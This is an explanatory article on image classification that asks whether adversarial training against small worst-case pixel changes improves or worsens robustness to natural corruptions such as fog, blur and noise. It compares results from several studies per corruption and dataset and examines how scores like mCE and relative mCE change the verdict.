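# Does Adversarial Training Help or Hurt Robustness to Natural Corruptions?

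## What are adversarial training and natural corruptions?

Adversarial training is a method of training a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a fixed limit, to increase the model's error as much as possible. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "frog" or "truck". Changing every pixel slightly, in a direction computed from the network itself, often turns a correct label into a wrong one, although a person still sees the same object. An input altered like this is called an adversarial example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network correctly read 99.2% of handwritten digits, but only 6.4% of the same digits after a simple attack.

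Pictures also suffer unintended damage from fog, camera shake, sensor noise and heavy compression. Researchers call such damage common or natural corruption, and it makes ordinary networks much less accurate. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021), a network trained in the usual way on small photographs correctly labelled 95.1% of clean test images and 74.6% of corrupted ones. The question here is whether training a network against tiny, deliberately chosen changes makes it better or worse at handling natural corruptions.

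### The training objective

In ordinary training, an engineer adjusts a network's weights until its average loss is small, the loss being a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training puts a worst case inside that average. The objective, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it and most later work uses, has two parts. The inner part is the largest loss, here called M, that an allowed change can cause on one image:

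$$M(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The outer part is the choice of weights that makes M as small as possible on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[M(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, written as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. 𝒟 is the distribution that the images and labels come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. The change to the image is δ, a list of numbers as long as x, and 𝒮 is the perturbation set, which contains every change that the adversary may choose from. (The adversary is a search procedure, not a person.)

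For each image, adversarial training finds the allowed change that does the most harm, then adjusts the weights to minimize the average harm across images. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no change in 𝒮 does much harm on that image, whatever attack produced it. This guarantee covers only changes in 𝒮, and the formula does not specifically account for natural corruptions such as fog.

### Norms and budgets

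Specifying 𝒮 requires a measure of how large a change is. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Computers store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

Three measures are common. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest absolute entry. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 ball of radius ε contains all changes whose norm is at most ε, and ε is the perturbation budget. The norms disagree sharply about what is small, as some arithmetic on a CIFAR-10 image makes plain:

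| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value moves by 100 steps out of 255 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| All 3,072 values move by 1 step | 0.004 | 0.217 | 12.0 |
| All 3,072 values move by 8 steps | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |

In an image with about 3,000 values, changing one value by 100 steps is a hundred times larger than changing every value by one step under the ℓ∞ norm, but about thirty times smaller under the ℓ1 norm.

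The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. If a pixel's red value is 120, the adversary may change it to anything from 112 to 128. It may also change green and blue by up to eight steps each, independently of the red and of every other pixel. Values must stay between 0 and 255, so a red of 250 can rise only to 255. A budget of 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm, which matters later, is much tighter. It lets the adversary change a single colour value by 25 steps, or every value in the image by less than half a step.

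Norm balls are a convenient substitute for what Mądry and colleagues wanted 𝒮 to contain, which was images that look alike to a person. They left better measures of similarity to future work. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had given a more basic reason for using the ℓ∞ ball. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every value changes by less than that.

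### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the worst input change for a neural network, so finding the inner maximum requires a search. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). With an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

1. Start from the original image plus a random change inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values, it indicates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
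3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the ball back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and t for the number of the step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

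On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps, using ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. Suppose a red value is 120 and the random start moves it to 115. If the gradient is positive at every step, the value rises by 2 each time and reaches 127 after six steps. The seventh step would take it to 129, but the projection cuts it to 128, the highest value ε allows. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change whenever it is longer than ε.

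The engineer then updates the weights on the altered images as usual and runs a new attack on the next batch. With seven attack steps and one weight update, each batch takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

PGD might stop at a poor local maximum and miss a far more harmful change elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images but at very similar losses, so the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is evidence rather than proof, and it covers only that family of attacks. Training on the altered images might also fail to lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that it does lower it when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition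 holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed a cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of full size:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

For a linear model, the one-step attack finds exactly the worst change in the ℓ∞ ball. For a deep network, it is an approximation that gets worse as ε grows. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack with a large budget, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Later researchers named this failure catastrophic overfitting. With small budgets, the one-step method works about as well as PGD and takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training, so Kireev and colleagues used it for all but their largest ℓ∞ budgets.

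### The corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test sets for natural corruptions. ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A program corrupts every image in 15 ways, at five severities each, which makes 75 test conditions. CIFAR-10-C applies the same design to CIFAR-10.

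| Group | Corruptions and what they imitate |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion (a moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing toward its subject) |
| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

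So the "natural" corruptions are computer-generated imitations of real-world damage to images. Where possible, the program also varies the damage from image to image. For example, each fog cloud is unique.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of the 15 test corruptions because they want to measure how well a network handles distortions it was not trained on, as people can handle a new photo filter. A network trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Earlier work had found that networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not handle other types well. Researchers may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and use routine cropping and mirroring. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide four extra corruptions for tuning methods: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

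Adversarial training fits these rules well because it uses no model of snow or blur. The most natural alternative, training on images with added Gaussian noise, fits them less well because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues flag their results for that method and note that dropping Gaussian noise from the test would not fix the problem, since the training also helps with the other noises. Choosing the budget ε by accuracy on the test corruptions is a subtler way of using the test set. Kireev and colleagues chose it this way, then checked that using the spare corruptions led to the same results.

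### Three accuracies

Much confusion on this subject comes from the word "robustness", which can refer to either of two quite different measurements. Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to image x, c for a corruption and C for the collection of corruptions. The quantities to keep apart are:

- Clean accuracy, the chance that f(x) = y on an unaltered test image.
- Corruption accuracy, the chance that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over the corruptions c in C and their severities.
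- Adversarial accuracy, the chance that f(x + δ) = y for every δ in 𝒮.

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. Many studies report the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's errors by those of a baseline network, instead of corruption accuracy.

Adversarial accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it, since a weak attack can fail to find changes that fool the network. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255 scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Recent studies mostly report results under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

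Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The architecture that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. They attributed the drop to the more complex boundary needed to keep a whole ball around each image on the correct side, rather than only separate the images, which requires a larger network. When trained with PGD, their smallest networks assigned every image to the same class.

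Nine years later, adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) reran PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and got 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18, and 87.49% and 50.96% with the larger WideResNet-28-10. They did not report an ordinarily trained network for comparison. Kireev and colleagues got 95.1% with ordinary training, but they used a variant of ResNet-18 and a different training recipe, so the gap of about twelve points is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues' method for easing the trade-off raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy to 83.69%.

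The loss in clean accuracy depends on the perturbation budget. At the much smaller ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, Kireev and colleagues kept 93.3% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy matters for corruption robustness because a network that misclassifies more clean images starts from a lower baseline on foggy ones.

### Why the answer is not obvious

Corruptions lie far outside the region that adversarial training covers. Kireev and colleagues found that the best ℓ2 budget for corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, and they measured the ℓ2 distance that each corruption moves an image. The mildest defocus blur moves it by 0.43 on average and the strongest brightness change by 12.95. They describe the gap as an order of magnitude, but the mean over all 75 conditions they measured is about 5.1, roughly fifty times the budget. Even the much larger ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74. Resistance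 to attacks fades soon after the attacker exceeds the training budget, which would suggest that adversarial training gives no help at the distances typical of corruptions.

However, the distance a corruption moves an image poorly predicts how much it harms accuracy. Fog and brightness move images about equally far, but fog reduces accuracy much more. For elastic distortion, the distance even falls as severity rises, from 7.37 at the mildest level to 4.76 at the strongest.

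The other difference is that corruptions don't depend on the network, whereas an attack is computed from the network's own gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, to show how much this matters. Small changes add up when every input value moves in the direction its weight favours, but mostly cancel when the directions are random. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. Under the one-step attack, these networks misread 86.2% or 90.4% of the digits, depending on the type of noise. An ordinarily trained network misread 89.4%, and an adversarially trained one misread 17.9%.

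Training on random noise is therefore poor preparation for attacks, but training on attacks may well help against random noise, as a rough calculation suggests. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs, a random change has to be about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as long as the worst-case change to move the output equally far. A budget of 0.1 against chosen changes would then correspond to random changes of length 5.5, which is about the distance of a typical corruption. But networks are not linear, and the calculation covers only changes that point in no particular direction, as Gaussian noise does. Fog brightens whole regions together and blur removes fine detail everywhere, so a network that resists small chosen changes is not guaranteed to be any steadier against them. The published results conflict. Kireev and colleagues found gains with a well-chosen budget, while *A Comprehensive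 Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found that adversarial training made most kinds of natural robustness worse.

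## Which corruptions improve and which get worse?

On small photographs, adversarial training raises accuracy on noise and some kinds of blur but lowers it on fog and low contrast. On full-size photographs, it lowers accuracy on most corruptions. The earliest experiments, from 2018 to 2020, had already produced conflicting results before Kireev and colleagues and Liu and colleagues disagreed. Most of those early experiments reused networks that other teams had trained to resist attacks.

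### Small photographs

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, had a geometric reason to expect gains, at least on noise. A linear classifier separates two classes along a flat boundary, and all its errors on a given image lie beyond that boundary. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes the classifier mislabel the image with probability μ. The distance d from the clean image to the nearest error is then

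$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, then d is 0.23. Noise of that strength typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by 5.54, more than twenty times as far. So a linear model that makes even a few errors in heavy noise must have an error very close to the clean image. At a given noise level, it can push that error further away only by making fewer mistakes in noise.

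For each test image, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which a real network made errors 1% of the time, and used PGD to find the distance to the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear prediction, and adversarial training increased both the noise level and the distance.

They then ran an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C. It was the one that Mądry and colleagues had released, trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network. A network trained on images with mild Gaussian noise did about as well, at 81.2%. Noise training helped more on noise, and adversarial training helped more on all five blurs. Both did much worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast. Ford and colleagues reported those two corruptions at each severity (accuracy in %):

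| Severity | Contrast, ordinary | Contrast, adversarial | Fog, ordinary | Fog, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.73 | 86.65 | 94.90 | 86.75 |
| 2 | 94.22 | 84.59 | 94.75 | 84.65 |
| 3 | 93.67 | 82.09 | 93.98 | 79.16 |
| 4 | 92.51 | 76.40 | 91.69 | 68.41 |
| 5 | 85.66 | 55.29 | 76.58 | 44.17 |

At the mildest severity, the adversarially trained network trails by about eight points on both contrast and fog, roughly its gap on clean images. At the highest severity, it trails by 30 points on contrast and 32 on fog, a steep increase that an average over severities doesn't show.

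*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) has the fullest comparison by corruption. It too uses Wide ResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10. Its version of the test includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur but not Gaussian noise or frost. The figures below are accuracy in %, averaged over the five severities, and the changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

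| Group | Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Clean images | 96.3 | 87.3 | −9.0 |
| Noise | Speckle | 70.4 | 81.8 | +11.4 |
| | Shot | 67.7 | 82.8 | +15.0 |
| | Impulse | 54.3 | 68.8 | +14.5 |
| Blur | Defocus | 84.6 | 83.6 | −1.0 |
| | Gaussian | 72.7 | 82.1 | +9.4 |
| | Glass | 56.8 | 80.2 | +23.4 |
| | Motion | 80.8 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| | Zoom | 80.5 | 82.8 | +2.3 |
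| Weather | Snow | 85.1 | 82.6 | −2.5 |
| | Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | −17.3 |
| | Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | −7.9 |
| Digital | Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | −5.3 |
| | Elastic | 86.0 | 81.8 | −4.3 |
| | Pixelate | 73.2 | 85.3 | +12.1 |
| | JPEG | 80.1 | 85.4 | +5.3 |
| | Average of the 15 | 77.3 | 81.0 | +3.7 |

Eight corruptions improve and seven get worse. All three noises improve by more than ten points. Among the blurs, glass and Gaussian blur improve a lot, zoom blur improves slightly, and defocus and motion blur barely change. All the weather corruptions get worse. Among the digital corruptions, pixelation and JPEG compression improve, while contrast and elastic distortion get worse. Yin and colleagues attribute these differences to the spatial frequencies that each corruption affects.

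Adversarial training helps most on the corruptions where the ordinary network is weakest. The ordinary network's accuracy ranges from 54% on impulse noise to 95% on brightness. The adversarially trained network stays between 80% and 87% on twelve of the fifteen corruptions, within about seven points of its clean accuracy, and falls below that range only on impulse noise, fog and contrast. It is less accurate than the ordinary network on seven corruptions, but the gap is smaller than the nine-point gap on clean images for all of them except fog.

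The size of the contrast loss depends heavily on which ordinary network is used for comparison. Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues almost certainly tested the same adversarially trained network, because the accuracies they report for it agree to within a tenth of a point on every corruption. On contrast, that network scores 15 points below Ford and colleagues' ordinary network, which averaged 92.2%, but 5 points below the one in the table, which averaged 82.3%. Yin and colleagues quote a fall from 85.66% to 55.29% at the most severe contrast level, but the 85.66% comes from Ford and colleagues' ordinary network, not the one in the table.

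### Full-size photographs

Ford and colleagues could not repeat their test on ImageNet because nobody had released a network for it that resisted strong attacks. Such networks soon appeared, and Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested two of them on ImageNet-C in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. One was a ResNet-50, and the other was a ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, with an added layer for removing noise. Both were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but the paper does not give the training budgets.

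Both networks had lower average corruption accuracy than their ordinarily trained counterparts, at 29.1% versus 39.2% for ResNet-50 and 35.0% versus 45.0% for ResNet-152. Fog and contrast were again the worst cases. On fog, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 5.8% for ResNet-50 and from 49.1% to 4.6% for ResNet-152. On contrast, it fell from 39.1% to 7.8% and from 42.8% to 9.3%, respectively. These two corruptions account for about half of each network's total drop in accuracy.

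Averaging the changes within each group, in percentage points, shows how far the ImageNet results depart from those on CIFAR-10:

| Group | CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | +13.7 | −9.4 | −1.7 |
| Blur | +6.8 | −6.6 | −12.5 |
| Weather | −9.2 | −19.4 | −14.3 |
| Digital | +2.0 | −4.9 | −9.1 |

The noise gains disappear on ImageNet. Performance on defocus blur, which barely changed on CIFAR-10, falls by 17 points in ResNet-50 and 23 in ResNet-152. Performance on pixelation still improves, by 8.6 points in ResNet-50 and 3.6 in ResNet-152. The two networks differ on glass blur, where ResNet-50 gains 4 points and ResNet-152 loses 1, and on snow, where ResNet-50 loses 8 points and ResNet-152 gains 3.

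Rusak and colleagues point out a conflict with earlier work by Daniel Kang and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped against elastic distortion and JPEG artefacts on 100 classes of ImageNet. The ResNet-152 lost a few points on both, but the ResNet-50 gained 2.9 points on JPEG and stayed level on elastic distortion, so the results for the two networks differ here too.

A third network came closer to the CIFAR-10 pattern. Another team had trained this network, an AlexNet (a much older and less accurate design), against universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools the network when added to almost any image, whereas PGD computes a new change for each image. Average corruption accuracy rose from 21.1% to 22.2%. Accuracy rose from about 10% to about 18% on the three noises and from 28.2% to 42.3% on pixelation, but fell from 18.1% to 4.3% on fog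 and from 14.7% to 4.8% on contrast. Excluding the noise corruptions, the average fell from 23.9% to 23.1%.

### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial training made things worse in most tests. Rusak and colleagues used MNIST-C, a version of the corruption benchmark for digits, and compared three robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design:

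| Training of the robust network | Clean accuracy, ordinary → robust (%) | MNIST-C accuracy, ordinary → robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, by Mądry and colleagues | 99.1 → 98.5 | 86.9 → 75.6 |
| A loss that gives provable robustness | 98.8 → 98.2 | 74.3 → 68.6 |
| Adversarial training with an ℓ2 attack | 99.5 → 99.0 | 89.8 → 87.0 |

Ford and colleagues had already tested Mądry and colleagues' digit network on four kinds of random damage. With pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. With strong Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9%. It beat the ordinary network only on small random warps of the digit, at 93.2% compared with 89.5%.

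They attribute the losses on MNIST to a shortcut that the dataset allows. Its digits are almost entirely black or white, so a network can resist small ℓ∞ changes by thresholding each pixel, which turns slightly grey pixels back to black or white. Pepper noise turns white pixels fully black, so thresholding doesn't undo it. A network that learned this trick would satisfy the adversarial training objective without becoming more robust in general. Photographs contain many shades in between, so the trick should work much less well on them. The MNIST losses are therefore weak evidence about photographs, but they show that robustness inside an ℓ∞ ball need not extend to random noise.

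### Stable predictions

The earliest report of a benefit comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich, but they measured something other than accuracy. They tested a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller images and fewer classes. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed the method in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Logits are the scores a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. The method adds a penalty to adversarial training when the logits for an image and its altered copy differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the norm for this model, ℓ∞, but no budget.

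The test was Tiny ImageNet-P, a companion to the corruption benchmark. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which an image changes slightly, for example by sliding one pixel at a time or gradually brightening. The main measure is the flip probability, the share of neighbouring frames on which the network's top label changes:

$$FP = \text{average over all sequences of}\;\; \frac{\text{number of label changes between neighbouring frames}}{n-1}$$

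Here n is the number of frames in a sequence. For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare each frame with the clean image. Logit pairing reduced the flip probability by 41% and a similar measure based on the top five labels by 40%.

A network that gives every frame the same wrong label has a flip probability of zero, so a stable network isn't necessarily accurate. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that batch normalization, a standard way of rescaling signals inside a network, made another model, VGG-19, more accurate on corrupted images but less stable on the sequences. Rusak and colleagues nevertheless list the logit pairing result as a gain on Tiny ImageNet-C, which tests accuracy.

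The result is also weak evidence that resistance to attacks causes the benefit, because other researchers soon broke the logit pairing defence. Hendrycks and Dietterich knew this but still thought the gain in stability was worth explaining.

### The claim that the two are independent

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that they are, because gains in one kind of robustness do not carry over to the other. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five broad classes from ImageNet (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish) and drew the perturbation budget for each adversarial example at random, from about 1.3/255 to 12.8/255. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on damaged images by its clean accuracy. They reached the same conclusions with ResNet-50. Their abstract uses the word "prove",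 but the evidence is experimental and comes from five classes.

They object that ImageNet-C contains three noises and four blurs but no rotations, translations or occlusions. They also found that the noises are nearly interchangeable. A network trained on Gaussian noise kept 98% of its clean accuracy on both salt-and-pepper and speckle noise, and the blurs behaved similarly. So they built a set of ten perturbations that has only one noise and one blur and includes changes such as rotation, translation and occlusion.

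How the corruptions are weighted can decide the result. The average gain from adversarial training in Yin and colleagues' table shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.1 if the three noises count as one corruption and the five blurs as another. If the four groups of corruptions count equally, the gain is 3.3 points.

### Differences that could explain the conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison between them isolates a cause.

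Image size is an obvious possible explanation. Networks like those Rusak and colleagues tested usually take ImageNet images at 224 × 224 pixels, about fifty times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image has. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early draft of their benchmark paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned that results on 32 × 32 images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. Small images don't guarantee a gain, though, since MNIST digits are even smaller. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

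The training budget varies too, and three early studies show little about its effect because none compared the same network at several budgets. Ford and colleagues and Yin and colleagues each tested a network trained at one fairly large budget, and Rusak and colleagues don't report the budgets behind the ImageNet results.

The comparison also depends on the metric. In Yin and colleagues' table, the adversarially trained network has higher average accuracy than the ordinary one (81.0% vs. 77.3%) but a worse mCE (108 vs. 100, where lower is better). Laugros and colleagues instead used a ratio to clean accuracy, and the logit pairing result concerns stability.

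JPEG compression also affects ImageNet-C scores. The dataset is released as JPEG files, so every image carries slight compression damage on top of its listed corruption. Ford and colleagues found that one network trained on noisy images scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise when they applied the noise directly, and 10% on the released files. Rusak and colleagues used the released files. The released CIFAR-10-C files don't have this extra compression.

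Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by different amounts on different datasets. The CIFAR-10 network lost 9 points. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, the ResNet-50 fell from 75.2% to 60.5% on clean ImageNet images, a larger drop than the ten points it lost on corrupted ones. Lower clean accuracy could therefore account for much of the loss on corrupted ImageNet images, but not for the collapse on fog and contrast. It explains very little on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues' network lost 0.6 points on clean digits and 11.3 on corrupted ones.

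## How should corruption error be scored when clean accuracy has fallen?

Adversarial training changes accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, so the same network can look more robust under one score and less robust under another. The table below shows how far the scores diverge for two CIFAR-10 networks that Yin and colleagues compared. Its last three rows are calculated from the networks' accuracies.

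| Score | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 87.3 | Ordinary |
| Average corruption accuracy (%) | 77.3 | 81.0 | Adversarial |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 108 | Ordinary |
| Fall from clean to corrupted accuracy (points) | 19.0 | 6.3 | Adversarial |
| Relative mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 44 | Adversarial |
| Share of clean accuracy lost (%) | 19.7 | 7.2 | Adversarial |

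### Average accuracy and mCE

E_c(f) is network f's error on corruption c, in % and averaged over the five severities, and E₀(f) is its error on clean images. Average corruption accuracy is 100 minus the unweighted mean of E_c(f) over the 15 corruptions.

The mCE first divides each error by the error of a baseline network b:

$$\mathrm{mCE}(f) = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{E_c(f)}{E_c(b)}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the baseline's error because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. But this also gives the most weight to corruptions on which the baseline rarely fails. Yin and colleagues used their ordinary network as the baseline, and it misclassified only 5% of the brightened images but 46% of those with impulse noise. An extra percentage point of error on brightness therefore adds 1.3 to the mCE,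 compared with 0.15 for impulse noise.

| Corruption | Error, ordinary (%) | Error, adversarial (%) | Plain ratio | Relative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.07 | 12.95 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| Fog | 10.03 | 27.37 | 2.73 | 2.32 |
| Contrast | 17.75 | 23.00 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| Glass blur | 43.23 | 19.83 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Impulse noise | 45.72 | 31.19 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The mCE averages the plain ratios, so brightness moves it almost three times as far as glass blur does, even though glass blur improves by 23 points and brightness gets worse by 8. Without brightness, the adversarially trained network would have an mCE of 98 and beat the ordinary network.

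Averaging ratios also tends to penalize a network whose errors are far above the baseline's on some corruptions and far below on others. Doubling the baseline's error adds 100 to a corruption's score, but halving it subtracts only 50. If the adversarially trained network is the baseline instead, the ordinary network's mCE is 120, so whichever network is the baseline looks better.

### The choice of baseline

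Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet as their baseline but wrote that "any baseline will do". For example, a baseline that is always wrong turns the mCE into the plain average error. Their claim is right if the aim is only to put corruptions on a common scale, but the choice of baseline can change which of two networks scores better.

AlexNet is so inaccurate on corrupted ImageNet images that its error rate is fairly similar across corruptions. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists its error rates, which range from 56% on brightness to 92% on impulse noise. The largest weight is therefore only 1.6 times the smallest, compared with nine times for Yin and colleagues' baseline. AlexNet's ImageNet errors aren't a proper baseline for CIFAR-10, but using them as weights there shows the effect of more even weighting. The ordinary network then scores 28.4 and the adversarially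 trained one 24.3, which puts the latter ahead again.

Researchers have not settled on one baseline for CIFAR-10-C. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), a paper on predicting a network's properties from its weights, uses a ResNet-18 as the baseline, with 19 corruption types. *AugMix* (2019), which introduced a data augmentation method, averages unnormalized errors on CIFAR-10-C but divides by AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C. Even switching between two ordinary networks of the same design can change the score. The adversarially trained network's contrast ratio is 1.30 with Yin and colleagues' ordinary network as the baseline and 2.9 with Ford and colleagues'.

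A geometric mean of the ratios would keep the order of the networks the same whichever baseline is used, because the baseline's errors cancel when one network's score is divided by another's. It gives the adversarially trained network 93 against the ordinary network's 100. It still measures proportional changes, so cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% counts as much as cutting it from 40% to 20%.

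### Correcting for clean error

Hendrycks and Dietterich saw that a network with a low clean error can have a better mCE than a steadier network while losing far more accuracy under corruption. Their relative mCE therefore subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

$$\text{Relative mCE}(f) = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{E_c(f)-E_0(f)}{E_c(b)-E_0(b)}$$

On the contrast corruption, the adversarially trained network's error rises from 12.75% on clean images to 23.00%, an increase of 10.25 points. The ordinary network's error rises from 3.74% to 17.75%, an increase of 14.01 points. The relative ratio is 10.25/14.01 = 0.73, which counts as an improvement even though the adversarially trained network misclassifies more of the low-contrast images. Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions on which its relative ratio is above 1.

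The correction also changes how ordinary networks compare. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7, yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible changes in relative robustness. On that evidence, the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate in general.

Subtracting clean error has a serious drawback for judging adversarial training, which raises clean error. A network that gives every image the same label is 10% accurate on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Corruption doesn't lower its accuracy, so its relative mCE is zero, a perfect score. Some of the smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD did give every image the same label. The denominator can also be tiny. Brightness adds only 1.33 points to the ordinary network's error, so a small change in that figure would change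 the ratio a lot.

A related score is the share of correctly classified clean images that the network gets wrong after corruption. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, call it the attack success rate and apply it to ImageNet-C, among other changes to images. In the notation used here, with f(x) for the network's label:

$$S_c(f) = \frac{\text{number of images with } f(x)=y \text{ and } f(c(x))\neq y}{\text{number of images with } f(x)=y}$$

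Computing this exactly requires the network's answers on each image before and after corruption. When only the accuracies are available, the usual substitute is the fall in accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which gives the 19.7% and 7.2% in the first table. The substitute is too low because corruption also turns some wrong answers into right ones, which offsets some of the losses. Zimmerli and colleagues compared the two calculations for 36 models and 19 kinds of change, and the substitute was too low by 3.1 percentage points on average. An adversarially trained network makes more errors on clean images that corruption could happen to correct, so the bias may favour it. The bias probably can't explain a gap of 12.5 points, but it could explain a gap of two or three.

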